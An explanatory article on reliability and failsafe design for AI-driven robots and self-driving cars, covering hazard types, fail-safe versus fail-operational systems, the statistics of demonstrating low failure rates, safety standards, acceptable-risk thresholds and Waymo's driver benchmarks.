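# Reliability and failsafe design for consumer robots and self-driving vehicles controlled by AI

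## What do reliable, safe and failsafe mean for a machine that decides for itself?

Self-driving cars, robot lawnmowers, robot vacuum cleaners and the first humanoid household robots all move among people with no training in how to behave around machines. In many of the newer ones, some or all of the decisions are made by a learned model, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that programmers wrote. Engineers use reliability and failsafe design to try to keep such machines from injuring anyone, by making failures rare and deciding in advance what the machine does when one occurs.

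Much depends on whether the machine can simply stop. A robot lawnmower can do so safely. When a sensor detects that someone has lifted it, the motor cuts out and the blade stops, and a motionless mower endangers almost nobody. A driverless car at 100 km/h covers nearly 28 metres every second. If its computers switch off in the middle lane of a motorway, it keeps rolling with nobody steering and no warning to the drivers behind. It therefore needs working sensors, steering and brakes until it reaches a place where it can stop safely.

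Experts have disagreed about how far a robot mower should be able to tilt before its lift sensor stops the blade. BSI's *Safety of household and similar appliances* (2015) is the British edition of the European standard for these machines, and its foreword records that the UK committee voted against approval out of concern that the sensor's 60° operating angle was excessive. A larger angle lets the mower cross bumps and banks without stopping, so the owner has to restart it less often, but it also leaves more room for a hand or foot to reach a turning blade. Makers do not rely on the sensor alone. Toro's *Operation Safety*, a robot mower manual, tells owners to press the stop button and wait until the blades are completely still before they handle the machine.

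### Reliability and safety

IEEE, the engineers' professional association, distinguishes reliability, which concerns whether a system performs its intended function, from safety, which concerns whether it causes unintended harm. A robot mower that keeps getting stuck on a molehill has a reliability problem, while one that cuts its owner's hand has a safety problem.

Making a self-driving car safer can make it less reliable. Suppose a robotaxi fleet completes 990 of every 1,000 trips, and the operator then changes the software so that a car pulls over whenever its cameras return an unclear picture. The fleet now completes only 950 of every 1,000 trips, but its cars hit fewer people in fog and glare. If the operator instead set the software to keep driving through poor visibility, the cars would finish nearly every trip but hit more people. The 40 extra abandoned trips are also failures, but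 they only interrupt the service, provided the cars stop somewhere harmless. Engineers reserve the term "dangerous failure" for a failure that can lead to injury. Reliability and safety do not always conflict, since better cameras would improve both.

In a column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, a safety engineer with nearly 40 years in the field makes the stronger claim that reliability is no substitute for safety. A gun that fires every time someone pulls the trigger is safe in an empty desert but unsafe in a crowded shopping mall. In a complex system, the way components interact can cause an accident even when every component works perfectly. For example, a self-driving car could brake hard for a plastic bag, exactly as its designers intended, and be hit by a lorry that cannot stop in time, even though nothing in either vehicle has broken. The column draws on hundreds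 of accident reports, which are a skewed sample because they leave out the crashes that reliable parts prevented. The reports therefore show that reliable parts are not enough for safety, but not that they matter little.

ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for electronic systems, defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", and risk as a combination of how probable harm is and how severe it would be. Harm here means injury to people, so a dented door does not count. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) conclude in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that there must be a threshold below which people accept the risk, though they add that a lawyer might demand a threshold of zero. How low the threshold should be, in failures per hour or per kilometre, is a separate and harder question.

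### Three sources of hazard

Some hazards begin with a random hardware fault, such as a corroded connector, a corrupted bit in a memory chip or a failed wheel sensor. Nobody can predict which car will have the fault, but across many identical parts, failures occur at a fairly steady rate. The traditional remedy is a backup part. If a part and its backup each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will rarely be out at the same time. But a single flood or power cut can disable both at once.

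A design error is a mistake in the program, the circuit or the requirements behind them. It is present in every copy of the product from the day of release, and a spare computer running the same program will repeat it. The column in Communications of the ACM gives the example of guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to the loss of an Ariane 5 when engineers reused it. Its author holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than from code that departs from good ones. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a paper from the same school of safety engineering, ranks removing a hazard, or reducing needless complexity, above adding redundant parts.

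Performance insufficiency, the least familiar of the three, means that the machine senses or decides too poorly for the situation, even though nothing is broken and the software does what its developers built it to do. The software firm itemis gives the example of a camera that fails to detect an obstacle in low sun. The car industry has a separate standard for this, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which complements ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions. The boundary with design errors is not sharp, because ISO groups gaps in the specification with weak performance, while most people would call a forgotten requirement a design error.

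With learned models, a larger share of failures comes from performance insufficiency. Wires still corrode and programmers still make mistakes, but a learned model typically fails for other reasons. When a model misses a pedestrian under a dark umbrella, the chip may have carried out every multiplication correctly and the code may contain no bug, but the training did not produce a model that recognises this pedestrian in this light.

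McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, trace the difficulty to the lack of a complete description of the task. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in details that nobody has ever fully written down, such as how much room to leave a wobbling cyclist or when to edge past a parked van. An autonomous machine must settle these details too, but developers who use machine learning give it examples of the task without defining the objectives directly. Without a complete specification to check against, it is hard to tell whether a system deviated from what was required or was never good enough.

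### From sensor to wheel

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous machine as a repeating cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In a car, cameras, radar and often laser scanners supply raw measurements. Perception software uses these to identify what is in the scene, such as a pedestrian on the kerb 40 metres ahead, facing the road. Prediction software estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, and actuation turns the plan into steering angle and brake pressure. A robot vacuum runs a simpler version of the cycle with a bumper, a map of the flat and two driven wheels.

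Errors early in the cycle are especially damaging because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the internal model misses a pedestrian, the planner may produce a plan that would be faultless only if the road were empty. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, this kind of mismatch between the controller's internal model and the real state of the world is the most common cause of accidents from unsafe control actions, whether the controller is a person or a computer.

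In a modular system, engineers build perception, prediction, planning and control as separate modules that pass defined data between them. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) credit this design with giving each module a clear objective and making failures comparatively easy to interpret. After a crash, an investigator can check whether the pedestrian was on the list of detected objects and, if she was, examine the prediction of her path. But developers may tune perception to score well at detecting objects in general, which is only loosely tied to driving well, and each hand-over between modules can discard information that the planner needed.

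An end-to-end model is a single learned model that turns sensor data directly into driving or movement commands. Developers train the whole model towards the final driving behaviour, so no information is lost at hand-written interfaces between its parts. The simplest kind learns to copy human drivers. Because human drivers seldom stray far from a sensible path, the training data contain few images taken from a bad position. Once the model drifts slightly off course, it receives images unlike those it trained on, responds to them less well, and drifts further. Developers have countered this by adding artificial disturbances to the training data so that the model also learns to recover.

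The two designs differ less in practice than on paper. Guan and colleagues point out that many current end-to-end systems keep internal stages for detecting objects, mapping and prediction, and train these stages together to improve the final plan. Modular cars also commonly use learned models for perception, so a manufacturer that keeps its modules separate has confined the unreadable part of the system without removing it.

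A learned model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Its developer can print out every one, but the model is unreadable in the sense that nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. In conventional software, "stop for a pedestrian on a crossing" corresponds to particular lines of code, which a reviewer can read and a programmer can correct. In a learned model, the same weights affect responses to pedestrians, shadows and road markings, so retraining to fix one mistake may change behaviour elsewhere. Engineers can still set requirements for the model as a whole, such as a minimum detection rate at a given distance, and measure its outputs against them. McDermid and colleagues base their method on this approach. However, such measurements cover only the situations in the test data, and they don't explain why the model succeeds there or show where it will start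 to fail.

### Levels, operating domains and products in use

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the usual scale for dividing the driving between person and machine. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automation with no limits on place or conditions. Three of its levels matter most here.

- **Level 2:** the system steers and controls speed, while the driver supervises it throughout and steps in whenever it acts wrongly.
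- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over within seconds of a request.
- **Level 4:** the system does all the driving under set conditions and, when it cannot continue, brings the vehicle to a stop without relying on anyone aboard.

The levels apply to a feature while it is switched on, so one car can offer Level 2 on city streets and Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam. They do not rank features by danger. McDermid and colleagues suspect that shared control, at around Levels 2 and 3, may carry more risk than Levels 4 and 5, because people find it hard to supervise a machine and to take over from it.

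Those set conditions, meaning the roads, places, weather and speeds the makers designed the system for, are called its operating domain. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A narrow domain makes safety easier to achieve, but it also requires the system to detect when it is about to leave the domain and respond safely. Household robots have operating domains too, even if nobody writes them down. McDermid and colleagues observe that a humanoid robot in a retirement home may be physically identical to one in a factory but operate among quite different hazards.

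On the road in 2026, ordinary buyers mostly encounter Level 2 systems, which drive under the owner's supervision. Safe Self Drive's consumer guide *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)* (2026) described Level 3 in February as stalling among consumers while driverless Level 4 robotaxis spread across major cities. In the home, robot vacuums and mowers are established products, and humanoids are only just arriving. A product-liability lawyer's article on the legal news site Mondaq says that Figure AI began home trials of its Figure 03 in late 2025, that Unitree is shipping its R1 at $4,900, and that 1X Technologies is selling its NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. According to the lawyer, NEO is roughly 60–70 per cent autonomous, and a remote operator wearing a virtual-reality headset does the rest. The article cites no published measurement for that figure, but it does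 suggest that home humanoids are still far from finished.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A fail-safe machine responds to a failure by going into a safe state, usually a stop. A fail-operational machine keeps working, perhaps at reduced performance, long enough to reach a safe state. The lifted mower is fail-safe, but the car on the motorway has to be fail-operational, at least for its steering, brakes and enough of its sensing to find a place to stop. An actively balanced robot, such as a two-legged humanoid, is also hard to make fail-safe, because it may fall on someone when it loses power.

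Writers on the subject use these words loosely, and Stolte and colleagues have proposed a stricter scheme. For a given combination of faults, f, they assign the system a value o(f), which is 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still performs its function, 0 if it stays safe but stops performing its function, and −1 in every other case. A system with o(f) = 0 is fail-safe for those faults, and one with o(f) = −1 is fail-unsafe. A system with o(f) = 1 is fail-operational if its remaining performance is at least as good as that expected of a healthy system, and fail-degraded if it is lower. This definition of "fail-operational" is narrower than the common one, which includes a car that can still drive to the hard shoulder with reduced performance.

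Their example is a car in which two electric motors turn the steering rack and no mechanical shaft links it to the steering wheel. Motor A develops a fault and stops applying force. On its own, motor A is fail-safe, because it has stopped working in a controlled way. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply the full force by itself, and fail-degraded if B can supply less than that but still enough to drive safely. If B can't supply enough to drive safely, the steering is unsafe even though motor A is fail-safe. A "fail-safe" rating on a component's data sheet is therefore little guide to whether the vehicle will stay safe when that component fails.

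Stopping is not always safe. An automated vehicle that cannot finish its trip must reach a stopped state, which the standards call the minimal risk condition. Stolte and colleagues warn that the risk in that condition may still exceed what people accept. A car stopped in a fast lane after dark is a likely example. Labels such as fail-safe also hold only for the faults that someone has considered. One overlooked combination of faults is enough to invalidate the claim that a whole system is fail-safe. An engineer would have to know every possible combination to make that claim honestly, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least".

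Stolte and colleagues assume that the specification is sufficient and that the designers have fully accounted for the limits of the technology. This is the scheme's most serious limit for machines that run on learned models, because performance insufficiency violates those assumptions. The second steering motor takes over when the first one detectably fails, but a camera that delivers a crisp picture of a seemingly empty road, with a pedestrian lost in the glare, raises no fault signal to trigger a backup.

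## What would absolute reliability require, and could anyone prove it?

An absolutely reliable machine would have a dangerous failure rate of exactly zero. However long it ran, it would never endanger anyone through a broken part, a design error or a misjudgement. No finite test can prove this, because a machine that fails rarely enough would probably pass too. For example, a home robot that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours on average has a 99% chance of completing a 1,000-hour test without a dangerous failure. A 100,000-hour test would catch most robots of that kind, but a robot that fails dangerously once in ten million hours on average would still have a 99% chance of passing.

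Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but such a proof may not replace testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ from that description. This is a serious problem for self-driving cars, because nobody has a formal description of everything that counts as a pedestrian. Engineers therefore claim only that the failure rate is below a stated limit, and ask how much testing would support that claim.

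### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the probability of a dangerous failure in any one hour, and assume that it stays the same from hour to hour and that the hours are independent. The machine gets through one hour safely with probability 1 − p, and through n hours with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence makes n large enough that a machine exactly at the limit would have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing:

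(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Claiming less than one failure per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free hours at 95 per cent confidence, or about 4,600 at 99 per cent. If the machine fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4.7/p hours in total to make the same claim at 95 per cent.

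In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain that "95 per cent confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5 per cent. This does not mean the machine has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely it was, before the test, that the machine met the limit.

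The most familiar strict target comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini note that regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. If a robot maker adopted the same figure for dangerous failures, the rule of three would require 3 billion failure-free hours. One robot running day and night would need about 342,000 years to reach that total, and 1,000 robots would need about 342 years.

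### Human driving as the target

Matching human drivers is an easier target. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death in about 3.7 million hours, or about 270 times the rate of one per billion hours. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat the human death rate.

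| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no such event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
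| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The 275 million miles come from the zero-failure rule, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

Measuring an improvement takes much longer, because a small number of deaths could easily be due to chance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to know the death rate to within 20 per cent. If a car really is 20 per cent better than human drivers, the 11 billion miles in the last row would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of showing it, and would take the hundred cars about 500 years to drive. If the car were only 5 per cent better, the distance would rise to 215 billion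 miles. The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. In 1994 the American rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles, so a car that was slightly safer than human drivers at the start of a long test might be less safe than them by the end.

The injury and crash columns are far more encouraging, since a company can drive a few million miles in months. But a car that crashes less overall does not necessarily kill fewer people. It might avoid hundreds of scrapes in car parks and still be worse than a human driver at noticing someone in the road at night.

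People still argue about the study. In December 2025 Strigini defended it on a mailing list for safety engineers (quoted in Jones 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). He said its conclusion is right when accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety and neither the car nor the way people use it changes. In practice, engineers usually have other evidence, and developers keep changing the car.

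### Why finding and fixing faults is not enough

Aviation engineers reached this impasse decades before the car industry did. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight in their paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The computer would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure.

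Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to plot how software reliability improved as faults were found and fixed. When they extended the curve to the aviation target, the time needed was impractically long. One program had failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. On the same trend, its developers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

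Littlewood and Strigini explain why finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. In one command and control system they analysed, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

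Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a system acts only once a day and each test of that action takes a tenth of a second, engineers can run enough tests to show that it meets the aviation target in about 16 months. A rarely used emergency stop is therefore much easier to test than software that makes ten driving decisions a second, provided the tests resemble real emergencies. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their own earlier paper and accept that fast, cheap computers now make very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether engineers can trust the test equipment, including how it determines what counts as a pass.

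### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should believe about a program after a test. If the observer starts with no opinion about the program and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, so the observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of surviving another billion.

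Anyone who builds a car or a robot has some grounds for confidence in it, and these can shorten the test. Zhao and colleagues recommend a cautious way of taking them into account, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence can support, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below this figure", and then draws a conclusion from the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with that belief.

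Suppose the limit is one dangerous failure per billion hours, and before any testing the engineers can justify 90 per cent confidence that their machine is at least a hundred times better than that. In the least favourable case, the machine has a 90 per cent chance of being exactly a hundred times better and a 10 per cent chance of being just over the limit. The formula of Zhao and colleagues then gives a 95 per cent probability that the machine meets the limit after about 755 million failure-free hours. That is a quarter of what the zero-failure rule requires, but it is still 86,000 years of running for a single machine. If the engineers could have justified 95 per cent confidence before testing, they would have needed no test at all. Most of the final confidence comes from the belief they started with, so it matters how they justified that belief.

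A good track record is one possible source of evidence. If a company has used the same development method n times and succeeded every time, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next product at (n + 1)/(n + 2), for an observer with no earlier opinion. Eight successes out of eight would give a 90 per cent chance. But each of those eight products would have had to demonstrate a failure rate below one per billion hours, which takes a vast number of hours in service. The ninth would also have to be very similar to them, and software engineers have no agreed way to measure similarity.

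Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that critical systems often need a rate below one failure in a billion demands. Testing cannot show this, so engineers usually rely on near-complete knowledge of how the system works and how it could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such knowledge infeasible for learned models. Zhao and colleagues look for it instead in the car's simple safety subsystems, which can stop the vehicle and might not need a learned model. Engineers can check those subsystems by conventional means, though one that relies on a learned model to see the road inherits some of that model's weaknesses.

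Even expert analysis deserves some scepticism. In the workshop slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) describes the costly analyses that support claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong". However, Littlewood and Strigini never set a fixed limit on what can be claimed for software, and they reject a common reading of their 1993 paper, that no software can ever support a claim better than about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. How much engineers can show depends on the system. A protection system with a few lines of code allows much stronger claims than an air traffic control network.

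### Two channels and their shared failures

Another way to reach a very low failure rate is to combine two ordinary channels, either of which can stop the machine. If each channel fails once in every 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail on the same demand once in a million. Engineers could test each channel in a few thousand trials and multiply the two failure rates to get the combined rate.

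Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures are common-cause failures, which disable both channels at once, as when water gets into a shared housing. These happen in 0.05 × 1/1,000 of demands, or 5 in every 100,000. Independent double failures add fewer than 1 in a million, so the pair still fails about 5 times in 100,000 demands, roughly fifty times the rate calculated by assuming independent failures. A third channel in the same housing would barely help, because the water would reach it too. If the channels shared half their failures, adding the second would only about halve the failure rate.

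For hardware, engineers can reduce the shared part by giving each channel its own housing and power supply. Software is harder to separate. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on one million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but different versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately make mistakes in the same places. Two learned models may also have the same trouble with a pedestrian in low sun, particularly if they were trained on similar data.

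Testing is also a poor way to measure the overlap. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but the true figure might be once in 10 million. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers could wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

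### What the hourly targets in standards cover

Product standards contain failure rates per hour, and manufacturers often quote the corresponding ratings. ISO 26262 has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A to D. Manufacturers assign a level by judging how severe an accident could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily someone could control it. For ASIL D, the strictest, the target is less than one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours for each safety goal, such as "the car must not steer by itself". ISO 13849-1, which covers machinery, including many robots, has a separate scale from Performance Level a to e. Level d corresponds to between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 10 million.

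Manufacturers can claim ASIL D without running a car for 300 million hours. They take known failure rates for chips, connectors and sensors, and calculate how often a combination of faults would defeat the safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini accept this calculation for physical failures, since parts wear out at measurable rates and engineers can keep them reasonably independent. It does not work for design errors, which have no such rates.

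The hourly figures therefore apply to random hardware faults. For software, the standards prescribe careful working methods, stricter at higher levels, but do not require a demonstrated failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard on which ISO 26262 is based, recommends statistical testing while recognising how hard it is to show very high reliability that way. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what reliability the recommended practices achieve.

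The figures also don't cover a learned model's misjudgements. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes ISO 26262 as fault-oriented. A car could have an accurately rated ASIL D computer that almost never miscalculates and still fail to detect one cyclist in every thousand.

### A million robots at home

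A failure rate that looks tiny for one machine can still produce many failures across a popular product. One million home robots that each run for 4 hours a day accumulate 1,000,000 × 4 × 365 = 1.46 billion hours a year. For each rate, the table shows how many dangerous failures to expect and how long a maker would need to verify the rate beforehand by running 1,000 test robots day and night.

| Dangerous failure rate | Failures per year among one million robots | Failure-free test hours for 95% confidence | Time with 1,000 test robots |
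|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million hours (weakest rate allowed at Performance Level d) | 1,460 | 3 million | 125 days |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 146 | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 per 100 million hours (ASIL D hardware target) | 15 | 300 million | 34 years |
| 1 per billion hours (airliner target) | 1.5 | 3 billion | 342 years |

Not every dangerous failure injures someone, since a robot arm that swings out of control may hit nothing. Still, 1,460 such swings a year in people's kitchens would be hard to defend. Any one robot would have about a one-in-700 chance of such a swing in a given year.

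Airliners meet their strict target over far fewer hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a rate of one failure per billion hours gives about a 10 per cent chance of a single failure among 1,000 aircraft in 30 years. That implies roughly 100 million flying hours, which the million home robots would pass in 25 days. If none of them failed dangerously, the robots would also accumulate the 3 billion hours needed to verify the airliner target in just over two years, but the test would have taken place in a million homes.

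### What happens to the evidence when the software changes

These calculations hold only if the machine stays the same throughout. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 15 months to cover 275 million miles. If the developer retrains the driving model during that time, the miles already driven are evidence about the old model's reliability. Retraining can have side effects, so the new version may have lost some of the old one's strengths.

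An update meant to improve safety also weakens the evidence of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that the damage a bad repair could do has no upper limit. To be confident that the program is even as reliable as it was before its last failure, engineers have to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Some large programs eventually reach a point where another repair is as likely to make them worse as better.

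Discarding all the miles driven before a software update would waste useful evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant through small updates if an unchanged safety subsystem catches most of the learned model's mistakes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new model makes new mistakes and the subsystem may be worse at catching them. After a thorough retraining or a move to another country, they treat the old and new failure rates as separate unknowns.

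Old evidence can still support a claim about a new situation if there are good reasons to think the new situation is no more dangerous than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in a city all winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14 per cent of winter driving situations and 9 per cent of summer ones, so the paper assumes 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. It also assumes 80 per cent initial confidence that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000 in each season. It aims to support the weaker claim that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer situations.

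In their example, confidence in the claim is 84.4 per cent after 200 failure-free summer situations. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises it to 89.9 per cent, the same increase as about 120 more summer ones would give. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter.

In that example, the season changes but the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, and these look harder. Weather records can show that summer has less rain, but no equivalent record exists for a retrained model. The most direct evidence that it is no worse than its predecessor would come from testing it, but relying on the predecessor's miles was supposed to avoid that testing.

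Old records are also less useful if they leave out what went wrong. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre. It can raise a false alarm, which makes the car brake unnecessarily, or miss a real hazard. If the log records only that the monitor "failed", an assessor cannot tell which error occurred. Salako and Muhammad find that even attempts to use such logs cautiously may lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

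One practical response is to expand the fleet in stages, using the safe operation of a small fleet to predict the safety of a slightly larger one. Researchers call this "confidence bootstrapping". *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports Bishop and colleagues' argument that it is inevitable, because any claim of safety made before release has a fair chance of being wrong. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why short steps help. After one million failure-free hours, and with no other evidence, there is a 91 per cent chance that the next 100,000 hours will also be free of dangerous failures, but only a 0.1 per cent chance for the next billion.

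The first users still bear a risk that nobody has measured, but there are fewer of them. If a home robot fails dangerously once in a million hours, a trial with 1,000 robots would produce one or two such failures a year. A maker that began with a million robots would see about four a day.

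## How safe must a product be before it may be sold or used?

Nobody can show that a car or a robot will never hurt anyone, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the first customer uses it. Engineers and lawmakers use four main thresholds, and the same car can meet one and fail another.

### Four thresholds

The easiest threshold to explain is that machines should do less harm than the people they replace. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took this position in 2017, saying that licensing such systems is justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving. The argument for this threshold is that people also die while waiting for a better car. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), crashes involving human drivers kill nearly 40,000 people a year in the United States. If cars that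 were 10 per cent safer than average did all the driving, they would prevent about 4,000 of those deaths each year.

The average driver is a low standard, though, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. If such drivers covered 5 per cent of the miles but caused half the deaths, the average death rate would be nearly twice the rate for everyone else. A sober, attentive driver who switched to a car that only matched the average would then be less safe.

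Many lawmakers therefore compare the car with a careful and competent driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey, takes "careful" to mean noticing risks in time and "competent" to mean having the skill to handle a critical situation. It adds that an overly careful driver makes a poor model, because a car that drove the same way would hold up traffic. But crash statistics don't separate careful and competent drivers from the rest, so developers have to build a model of such a driver.

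British workplace safety law instead requires an employer to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If an extra sensor cost £50 per car and prevented one death for every 100,000 cars fitted with it, the maker would be spending £5 million per life saved, and could leave the sensor out only by showing that this was grossly disproportionate. Under this rule, the maker of a car that is already safer than any human driver must still improve it when an improvement is cheap. But the calculation needs an estimate of the deaths prevented, which is hard to make for a change to a learned model.

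The car industry mostly uses the fourth threshold, the absence of unreasonable risk, which is also how ISO 26262 defines safety. This threshold covers more than crash averages but contains no number, so each company initially decides for itself what counts as unreasonable. *Safe to Deploy* describes how Waymo, a robotaxi company, applies it. Before Waymo releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle, it checks twelve criteria, and internal committees decide whether the remaining risk is within targets set beforehand. Waymo acknowledges that companies have no agreed way of making this judgement.

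### Which human?

Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) introduced the public to NIEON, the company's model of a good driver. The name stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, meaning one who is never drunk or sleepy and always watches the road ahead. Waymo says that a driver this consistent "simply does not exist in the human population".

The hard part of such a model is deciding when the driver reacts. Laboratory studies typically time how long a person takes to respond to a sound or a brake light, but on a real road it is often unclear when to start timing. Waymo starts when events depart from what the driver expected. The modelled driver reacts quickly if the car in front brakes hard without warning, because the surprise is abrupt, and later if a situation goes wrong gradually.

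Waymo tested the NIEON model and its own driving software on simulated versions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Each took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent and reduced the risk by 93 per cent. Waymo was evaluating its own software, and both avoidance figures are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the set of crashes was small.

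The comparison also began only after the conflict had started. Good drivers avoid many crashes earlier, by slowing down before anything goes wrong. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a later study using NIEON, distinguishes the ability to avoid conflicts from the ability to respond to them, and measures the response.

That distinction became a public argument after a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside was passing a queue of vehicles near an elementary school at 17 mph. A nine-year-old girl got out of one of the queued vehicles and ran into the road from behind a large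 SUV. The car braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before the crash site.

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before hitting the pedestrian and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the human driver in the model would have hit her with more than five times the energy. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, told Axios that a careful driver would not have needed a panic stop, because they would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

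A rough calculation shows how much the outcome depends on approach speed. It assumes that the attentive human takes 0.8 seconds to start braking and then slows by 8 metres per second each second. To hit the girl at 14 mph after approaching at 17 mph, that driver must have first seen her from about 7.2 metres away. From the same distance, the driver would have hit her at about 9 mph if approaching at 15 mph, and would have stopped about a metre short if approaching at 12 mph. The calculation ignores the girl's own movement, which would also have changed the outcome. A driver with ordinary reflexes and a lower speed could have done better than the robot, but the same driver at 17 mph would have done much worse. The NTSB's preliminary report did not determine the cause.

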